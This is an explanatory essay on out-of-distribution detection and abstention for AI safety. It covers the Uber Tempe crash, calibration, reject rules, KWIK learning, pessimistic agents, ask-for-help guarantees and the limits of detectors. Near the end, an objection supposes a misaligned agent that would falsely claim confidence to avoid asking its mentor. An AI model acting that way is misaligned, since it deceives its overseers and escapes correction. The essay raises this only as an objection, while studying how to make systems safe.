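# "Knowing When You Don't Know": Out-of-Distribution Detection as a Safety Problem

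## What it means for a system to know when it does not know

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source or kind than a machine-learning system's training data. It matters for safety because such systems still produce an output when the input is unfamiliar. A classifier with only two labels, "cat" and "dog", will return one of them for a photograph of an aeroplane, sometimes with high confidence. The safety goal called "knowing when you don't know" is for the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and then abstain, act cautiously or ask for help. "Knowing" here means having a measurable score that separates the system's reliable outputs from its unreliable ones, and a rule for acting on that score.

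### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It first labeled her a vehicle, alternated several times between "other" and vehicle, then switched to bicycle at 2.6 seconds before impact, to "other" at 1.5 and back to bicycle at 1.2, without ever labeling her a pedestrian.

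Each time the label changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions and had no track from which to predict a path. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had designed it that way because it worried that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

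*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by UC Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut, cites the crash as a case of harm from a system that failed to generalize, but that was only one of the failures involved. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, as she was streaming video on her phone. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber could also have foreseen a jaywalker, since its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported people crossing mid-block. The software could label an object "unknown", and its repeated switching between labels was a further sign of trouble. But the designers had made it treat unknown objects as stationary, which is close to the least cautious assumption available. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history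 when its label changed, to allow for jaywalkers, and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

### Two demands on a deployed system

The standard statement of the problem in AI safety is section 7 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues' research agenda on machine-learning accidents. It describes a model that is trained on one distribution of data, p0, and then used on another, p*. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between training and use in the joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y. The inputs may change, the correct answers to the same inputs may change, or both.

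Amodei and colleagues want a model to often perform well on the test distribution p*, and to know when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or bring in a human. A system can do the second without the first. A speech recognizer trained only on clean recordings may transcribe badly in a noisy room, but it is still fairly safe if its confidence drops along with its accuracy. Amodei and colleagues had seen their own speech systems transcribe noisy audio badly while remaining highly confident.

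Confident errors give no warning. A hospital can send a case to a doctor when a diagnostic classifier reports low confidence, but nobody checks a wrong answer given with high confidence. Safety checks that rely on trained models have the same problem. For example, a vision system that checks whether a route is clear can miss the obstacles it is meant to detect and report that the route is clear.

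One way to analyze shift is to assume that only the distribution of inputs changes, which is called "covariate shift". Under this assumption, p0(y|x) = p*(y|x), so a given input has the same probability of each answer in both settings. Developers can then use the training data to estimate how the model will perform on new data. They weight each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), so that an input four times as common in use as in training counts four times. This estimate would be most useful when the two input distributions are far apart, but that is also when it becomes highly unstable.

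Worse, nobody can test the assumption, because it concerns the right answers, and developers usually have plenty of labelled data from training but little or none from deployment. Suppose a cleaning robot learned in a factory to use a harsh solvent on grey floors, and it now works in an office where the solvent ruins the grey floor. The two floors look alike on camera, so a check on the images alone would find no shift.

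Some of the alternatives in the 2016 agenda are less ambitious. One of them, unsupervised risk estimation, is meant only to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled inputs. It could in principle succeed even where accurate prediction is impossible, since it would then only need to report a high error rate. But it too needs assumptions, for instance that certain errors are statistically independent.

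Detecting an unfamiliar input also doesn't settle what the system should do next. The obvious option is to ask a person, but when the output is complex it may be unclear what to ask, and sometimes there is no time. Another option is to fall back on a conservative policy. Methods for computing such policies existed in 2016, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined them with the detection of OOD failures. An agent that can act may also gather information, for example by moving closer to the speaker in a noisy room or trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. A car at 44 mph has fewer options, and unlike a classifier that declines to answer, it keeps moving if it does nothing.

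### Three meanings of the phrase

Different fields use different terms for this ability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes of systems that "know what they don't know" and gives "uncertainty quantification" as the technical name. Learning theorists have a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which a learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times but may not be wrong. Models that may decline to predict are older than these terms, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces them back to papers from 1970. OOD detection for deep networks dates only from about 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed using the probability a model gives its top answer to detect both mistakes and inputs unlike its training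 data.

Using one score for both jobs is convenient, but it blurs the different meanings of "the system doesn't know." The phrase can mean that the input is new, that the answer is probably wrong, or that it is unclear what the designers would want.

A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about a new one. Many pictures in ImageNet, a photo collection used as a standard test for classifiers, contain objects from several of its classes. If a picture shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, nothing about the desk is new, but a classifier that must pick one label will reasonably split its probability between them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that classifiers were much less certain on such pictures than on other ImageNet images. Detectors based on that uncertainty could barely tell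 these pictures from pictures of classes absent from training, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the opposite case, a cat-and-dog classifier confidently calls an aeroplane a dog, although aeroplanes are new to it. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish "novelty rejection" from "ambiguity rejection". A filter placed in front of the model can judge novelty from the input alone, while judging ambiguity generally requires information from the model itself.

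Unclear intent is a separate problem. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit the training data equally well. The robot might predict perfectly that its arm will knock the vase over and still not know whether that would be bad. Intent can also be unclear when the input is ordinary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones and means land lines, while the model answers about cellphones. Nothing in the text of the question shows which kind the user meant.

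A further distinction, between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty, applies across these three. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data or knowledge, and more data could remove it. Irreducible (or "aleatoric") uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, as with a coin flip. A common way to separate them is to train several models and compare their answers. If one model puts 90% on "cat" and another puts 10%, the average is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Each model alone has about 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement and count as epistemic. If both models put 50% on "cat", they agree, and the whole bit counts as irreducible.

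Li and colleagues object to using the epistemic part of uncertainty as an OOD detector. As training data from the same source accumulates, the models' predictions converge and the epistemic part shrinks towards zero, even though the system can still receive foreign inputs. The objection is strong against models with a fixed set of parameters, but weaker against methods flexible enough that their models' predictions still differ wherever they have no data. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the system can observe. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an outcome may look random only because the data lack a feature that would determine it. In the vase example, asking the owner would resolve the uncertainty, but a thousand more recordings of empty counters would not reduce it.

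### Calibration

Any rule for declining needs a number to work with, usually the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

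ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, and it gets 54 right, or 90%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 65%, and it gets 20 right, or 50%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. For high-risk uses, the same 2017 paper describes a stricter measure, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

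A low ECE is weaker evidence than it seems. As *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that an accurate model with uniformly high confidence can score deceptively well. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and reports 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence does not indicate which 3% of its answers are wrong.

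The bigger limitation for safety is that ECE measures calibration on one set of test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. This is reassuring for inputs like ImageNet's. If the model that always reports 99% confidence is used in a setting where it is right 60% of the time, its ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.39, even though the model hasn't changed.

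### When to abstain

The classic rule for declining comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on what pattern-recognition researchers call the reject option. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining scores 0. A system whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c from answering. That beats zero when p(1 + c) > c, so the system should answer only if

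p > c/(1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answer only above | Expected score from answering at p = 0.8 | Better choice at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | abstain |

With c = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Most exams and most tests of language models work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes instead to tell the model the confidence threshold t and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, the penalty that makes t the break-even confidence. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, as in the last row of the table.

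Outside an exam, abstaining usually carries a penalty. If that penalty is a points, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), so with c = 9 and a = 1 the system should answer when it is at least 80% confident. Uber's one-second delay reflected a crude judgement of this sort, weighing the harm of braking unnecessarily against the harm of failing to brake. In general, a stricter threshold leaves fewer errors among the answers given but sends more cases, including some the system would have got right, to whoever handles the rejects.

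This assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose c = 9 again, and a model reports 95% on each of 100 familiar inputs. It clears the threshold, answers them all, gets 95 right and scores 95 − 45 = 50. Suppose it also reports 95% on each of 100 unfamiliar inputs but gets only 60 right. Under the rule it still answers them all, and it scores 60 − 360 = −300, when it would have scored 0 by abstaining.

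If a model overstates its confidence by a consistent amount, its owner can correct for this by raising the threshold. This doesn't work when the model gives the same 95% confidence to inputs it handles well and inputs it handles badly, because every threshold then accepts both groups or rejects both. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed a milder version of the problem. Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are known exactly. When they are estimated, there are cases where no single threshold produces the right set of rejections. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this by classifying five kinds of ground cover in remote-sensing images of English farmland. At rejection rates up to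 20%, the separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule, but they were chosen using the test images, so the gain is probably overstated.

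## What can be proved about learners that may decline or ask for help

Chow's threshold rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Learning theorists instead define a learner that may decline to answer, make assumptions about its environment, and prove limits on how often it will decline and how often it will be wrong. Whether these proofs help with safety depends mostly on whether a real system could satisfy the assumptions.

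### The KWIK protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined KWIK learning as a game between a learner and its environment:

1. Both know the hypothesis class, which is the set of rules that might be true, and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks the true rule from the class and then picks inputs one at a time. It may choose both to make things as hard as possible for the learner.
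3. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
4. A prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single worse one makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
5. After "I don't know", the learner observes the right output, sometimes with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.
6. Over the whole run, the number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a bound B(ε, δ).

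Most guarantees in learning theory cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. This framework doesn't require later inputs to resemble earlier ones, which makes it attractive for dealing with distribution shift. The numbers ε and δ matter when observations are noisy. For example, to predict a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε = 0.05, with at most a δ = 0.05 chance of failure, a learner can say "I don't know" for 738 flips and then report the share that came up heads.

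Li, Littman and Walsh motivate the framework with an example in which an agent must find which of three routes through a network has the lowest total cost. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them. Every route includes four edges with features [1, 1, 1]. The top route adds two edges with [0, 0, 1], the middle route adds one with [1, 0, 0], and the bottom route adds one with [0, 1, 1] and one with [0, 0, 0]. The total costs are therefore 12 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom.

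The agent starts with the middle route, which has the fewest edges, and learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might produce the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations perfectly. With those weights, the predicted costs of the routes are 14, 13 and 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top one costs less.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the ones it has seen. Since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], the [0, 1, 1] edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. An edge with [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing, so the bottom route costs 14. But no combination of the observed edges gives [0, 0, 1], so its cost could be anything. The agent assumes for now that it is zero, tries the top route, and finds that it is zero. Now it can solve for all the weights. With d features, such an agent takes a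 suboptimal route at most d times, because each such trip reveals a cost that it could not have calculated.

When the hypothesis class is finite and there is no noise, a simple "enumeration" algorithm works. Suppose a bar has 10 regulars. One is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner sees who is in the bar and must predict whether a fight will break out. There are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and the learner keeps a list of those that fit everything it has seen so far. If they all imply the same outcome, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens, and crosses off the pairs that were wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so the learner can say it at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for each group might say it 1,024 times, once for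 every possible group.

A single answer often eliminates far more. If regulars 1 and 2 are alone in the bar and a fight breaks out, the instigator is one of them and the peacemaker is one of the other eight, which leaves 16 pairs. The learner can then predict that there will be no fight when only regulars 3, 4 and 5 are there. If 1, 2 and 3 come in together, it has to say "I don't know", since 3 might be the peacemaker.

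### The price of never being wrong

Some rules that are easy to learn by guessing are impractical to learn under KWIK. One example is a conjunction, such as "the alarm sounds only if switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on". With n switches, a learner that guesses "no alarm" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 switches, that means at most 41 mistakes for the guessing learner, while the KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" roughly a million times.

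*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an even starker example, which works like a combination lock. Exactly one of 2^n codes is right. A learner that predicts "wrong code" for every new code will make at most one mistake. A learner that may never be wrong has to answer "I don't know" to every new code until it has seen the right one or only one code is left.

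They then asked how much a few permitted mistakes would help. Suppose the learner may make one mistake and starts with H hypotheses. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses are in the minority. If the minority is smaller than √H, the learner goes with the majority, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least √H hypotheses, so there can be at most √H of them before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √H hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can finish from there. The total is at most 2√H, which a slightly cleverer threshold reduces to √(2H). With k permitted mistakes, the bound is (k + 1) × H^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses:

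| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

So most of a KWIK learner's "I don't know" answers come from the requirement that it make no mistakes. But this result is of limited use for safety, because the model assumes the learner sees the right answer after every prediction, and a deployed system often gets no correction. The bound also ignores how bad each mistake is, so it gives little assurance where one mistake can kill someone.

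KWIK also assumes that the hypothesis class contains the truth. If it doesn't, the learner can be confidently wrong. Suppose the bar has two instigators, regulars 1 and 3. After the fight between 1 and 2, all 16 remaining pairs imply that 3, 4 and 5 will not fight, so the learner predicts no fight, but one breaks out. Li, Littman and Walsh left adapting KWIK to this situation as an open problem. This situation matters most for safety, because a system that meets something its designers did not foresee may have no correct hypothesis.

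### From exploring to holding back

Li, Littman and Walsh developed KWIK to explain why certain reinforcement-learning algorithms explore efficiently. Those algorithms send the agent towards whatever it does not yet know. In the route example, the agent assumes that an unknown edge adds nothing to the trip and tries it, which is sensible if the worst outcome is a longer trip. Safety proposals instead use the learner's "I don't know" to make the agent stop or ask for help.

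In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, put this on their research agenda as "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim is for a system to detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and to tell a person. One method based on KWIK is to keep a panel of predictors, answer only when all those with a good record agree to within ε, and otherwise ask a person and score the predictors against the reply. This works for a panel of 100 if one of them is good. But KWIK guarantees have proved hard to get for classes much richer than small finite sets and linear rules, and a neural network is much richer than either.

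Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can act even when its models of the world disagree. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it on the evidence. At each step, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and prefers the plan with the highest rating.

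An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then computes how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses if the result beats the agent's own worst-case rating by a random margin, or if that rating is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

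Their main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The proof uses the fact that, for any event E the agent's models are powerful enough to compute, one of those models matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can distinguish this "doom model" from the truth. If β is high enough, the doom model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause E gets a worst-case rating of zero. This holds even if the designers can't describe E.

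However, the required pessimism may be extreme. The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the doom model's prior probability. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999, though letting the mentor act alone at first could raise w a lot. The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent this cautious would leave most innovation to its mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by coin flip and one yields twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that action.

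Like KWIK, the proof assumes that the true world is among the models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. They present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Asking a mentor when errors are irreparable

Other work replaces probabilities over worlds with a measure of how similar two situations are. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the choice can't be undone. The agent can't know in advance which is which, so no algorithm that learns only by trying actions can guarantee a good result. Many earlier guarantees avoid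 the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Others compare the agent only with what was still achievable from where it ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as doing perfectly well.

A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the problem, but an agent that asks at every step is of little use. To ask less often, it must reuse old advice in new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the assumption that permits this "local generalization". Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

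|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Following advice given for a similar situation is almost as safe as following advice given for the current one, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the range of situations into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section is no help in another. Each wrong choice is only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up. With L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million steps, a wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 500 times and guesses in the sections it hasn't asked about will make about 475,000 wrong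 choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000.

The positive results also limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. They require it to come from a class with finite VC or Littlestone dimension, which rules out policies that can vary arbitrarily from one section to the next. With VC dimension, the situations must also not be too concentrated. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. The agent takes the proposed action only if the mentor chose that same action when asked for help in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one. Otherwise it asks. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check keeps each mistake small.

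Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that this brings the rate of asking to zero as the time horizon grows, and does the same for the agent's risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same place. Both regret per step and the rate of asking go to zero. The agent ends up about as good as its mentor, so it would be reckless if the mentor were.

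Both bounds go to zero slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, the bounds shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the rate of asking falls to 10% after 10,000 steps with n = 1, and after 10^22 steps with n = 10. For a small camera image, n is in the thousands. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent that starts with a body of recorded advice might do much better. Still, the theorem shows that self-sufficiency is possible in principle, but gives almost no indication of whether a system would reach it within its lifetime. According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

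### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent has a policy from training and can only follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. One point represents the familiar situation, where the policy is known to earn a positive reward, and an input's distance from that point measures how far out of distribution it is. The reward can change with distance at a rate of at most L.

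Two impossibility results concern very distant inputs. If such inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always follows its policy on the first step, as standard exploring algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is very distant, no algorithm does well, however cautious, because acting might be disastrous and never acting might waste every opportunity.

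Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on any input further away than the natural logarithm of the number of steps, about 14 for a million steps. It divides the region within that limit into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until evidence shows that the policy is harmful there. Regret per step, this time measured against the best possible choices, goes to zero if inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution.

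The agent therefore still learns by making mistakes, and the distance limit only caps how bad they can be. If L = 1, the cap in this example is around 14 times the largest possible gain, which may be too high for some applications. The algorithm also needs to know L in advance, but working out how quickly a policy can go wrong outside its training data is much of the problem.

### Can a system learn to detect unfamiliar inputs?

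All the distance-based results assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly. A real system would have to learn to measure it, usually from ordinary data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 paper by Zhen Fang and colleagues, proves that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in several general settings. The learner in the paper's model sees only examples from the training distribution and must then sort a mixture of inputs from inside and outside that distribution.

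If the same input can come from either source, some errors are unavoidable, as with the grey floors from the solvent example, which look alike in the factory and the office. But detection can be impossible even if the two kinds of input never coincide. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no algorithm works for every such case, even one with no limit on how many examples it may collect before it stops. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. However many examples the learner has, infinitely many boundaries between ordinary and foreign inputs fit them all.

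Detection is learnable under some extra assumptions. Suppose a gap wider than some known distance τ separates ordinary inputs from foreign ones. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a foreign input, and it will wrongly reject fewer ordinary ones as examples accumulate. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They found that detection is also learnable without a gap if the probability density of either kind of input is smooth enough. Fang (2024) notes in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable.

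So the impossibility results show only that no detector can work without assumptions about how foreign inputs differ from ordinary ones. They are consistent with the ask-for-help theorems, which assume a suitable distance is given, but they suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding that distance.

### Objections to relying on a mentor

The most direct objection is that this distance depends on how one describes the situations. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, are close together if described only by size. But if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, advice about one would be dangerous for the other. Plaut replies that a better description would place the spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to have this description as long as it can tell how far a situation is from those it has asked about. Existing OOD detectors might provide this distance, but Plaut lists as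 an open question whether they in effect measure it under a suitable description. When he and his colleagues used several detectors to decide when an agent should ask for help in the video game CoinRun, the more sophisticated ones did no better than asking at random.

Mentors are also scarce, and people are slow to respond. Plaut answers that an agent that asks for help only when it needs to takes much less of a person's time than one that needs constant watching. He says it can do nothing, or something known to be safe, until help arrives. Doing nothing can itself be dangerous, though, as in the Tempe crash. Plaut adds that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without some supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to make companies do it anyway, which is one reason he also studies abstention.

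Asking a mentor what to do has one advantage over having a supervisor veto bad actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never take those actions. A mentor only has to act safely, which can be easier than spotting danger in someone else's plan.

The hardest objection is that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its designers', would not ask for help. It could claim to be confident when it isn't and carry on. Plaut accepts that this is probably true, but he intends asking for help to be part of training, not a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its own objective, so that asking would help it learn what it is supposed to do. That is a reasonable aim, but the theorems do not prove that training can achieve it. They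 describe an algorithm that asks whenever its rule requires it, and a trained network might learn a different rule.

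## Laboratory tests on classifiers and game-playing agents

The ask-for-help theorems assume that an agent can tell how unfamiliar its situation is. Laboratory tests measure how well real detectors do this. Researchers usually train a model on one dataset, then mix test inputs from that dataset with inputs from another. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is.

The standard measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two foreign images score 3 and 5. The foreign image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

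AUROC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it also doesn't reflect how rare foreign inputs are, which matters a lot in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is foreign, then out of 100,000 inputs it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 4,995. Only about one in 63 flagged inputs would be foreign.

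### Confidence as a detector

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. The detector treats a low MSP as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

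Exponentiation turns small leads in the raw scores into high confidence. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives over 99%. An input can produce such a lead without resembling anything in the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. So the MSP can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is badly wrong as a probability.

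| Trained on | Foreign inputs | Average MSP on foreign inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles) | photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | letters in various typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| Wall Street Journal text | tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Wall Street Journal text | weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

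The last two rows are for a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The detector did much worse on weblogs, which read more like newspaper text, than on tweets. Even so, Li and colleagues still counted the MSP among the most competitive methods in 2025.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* uses a method called temperature scaling to make a classifier's confidence better match its accuracy. The method divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax. With two classes and T = 2, a lead of 3 in raw score becomes 1.5, and the top probability falls from 95% to 82%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. In one network, the best T rose throughout training as its predictions became more sharply peaked.

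Temperature scaling cut the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin from 35.5% to 4.7% for ResNet-110, a network trained on photos from 100 classes. But for a larger network on ImageNet, the gap stayed at about 12%.

Temperature scaling is tuned on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) points out that the method has no mechanism for improving calibration on shifted data. With two classes, it also can't improve OOD detection, because it divides the gap between the class scores by the same number for every input, which leaves the inputs in the same order of confidence.

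### The likelihood paradox

A generative model seems better suited than a classifier to recognising out-of-distribution inputs, because it learns a probability density over the inputs rather than only what separates the classes. A detector could then reject any input with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.464 and photos of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house-number photo a density around 2^3,300 times that of a typical image of the kind it was trained on.

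Two other types of generative model made the same mistake. Models trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits also made it, but a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 did not. Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 model never produced house numbers when the researchers sampled from it.

This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, and a very dense region can be so small that it contains almost no probability. In a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over images where each of the 3,072 numbers varies independently around mid-grey with standard deviation σ, the densest point is a uniformly grey image. A sample would resemble that image only if all 3,072 numbers fell near their averages at once. Each squared deviation averages σ², so the squared distance from the grey image averages 3,072σ², and the distance is typically about 55σ. Nearly every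 sample lies between 52σ and 59σ from the grey image.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. The method worked in many of the hard cases, but its results on a given pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

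Later researchers have disputed this explanation. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) offer a different one, based on how simple the foreign images are. They look at an image's "local intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent directions in which one can change the image while keeping the model's density high. Simple images have few such directions, so the model can assign high density to a very thin region around them that contains almost no probability.

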